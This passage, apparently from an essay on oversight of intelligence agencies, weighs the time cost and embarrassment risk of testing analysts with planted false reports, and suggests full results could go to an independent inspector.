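Even if these guesses are too low by half, the first year would take less than 1% of the analysts' combined working time. An agency might worry more about the results than the hours. A finding that its analysts miss four planted errors in ten would embarrass its leaders and could encourage a hostile state to feed it false reports. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but the agency could still give the full results to an independent inspector.
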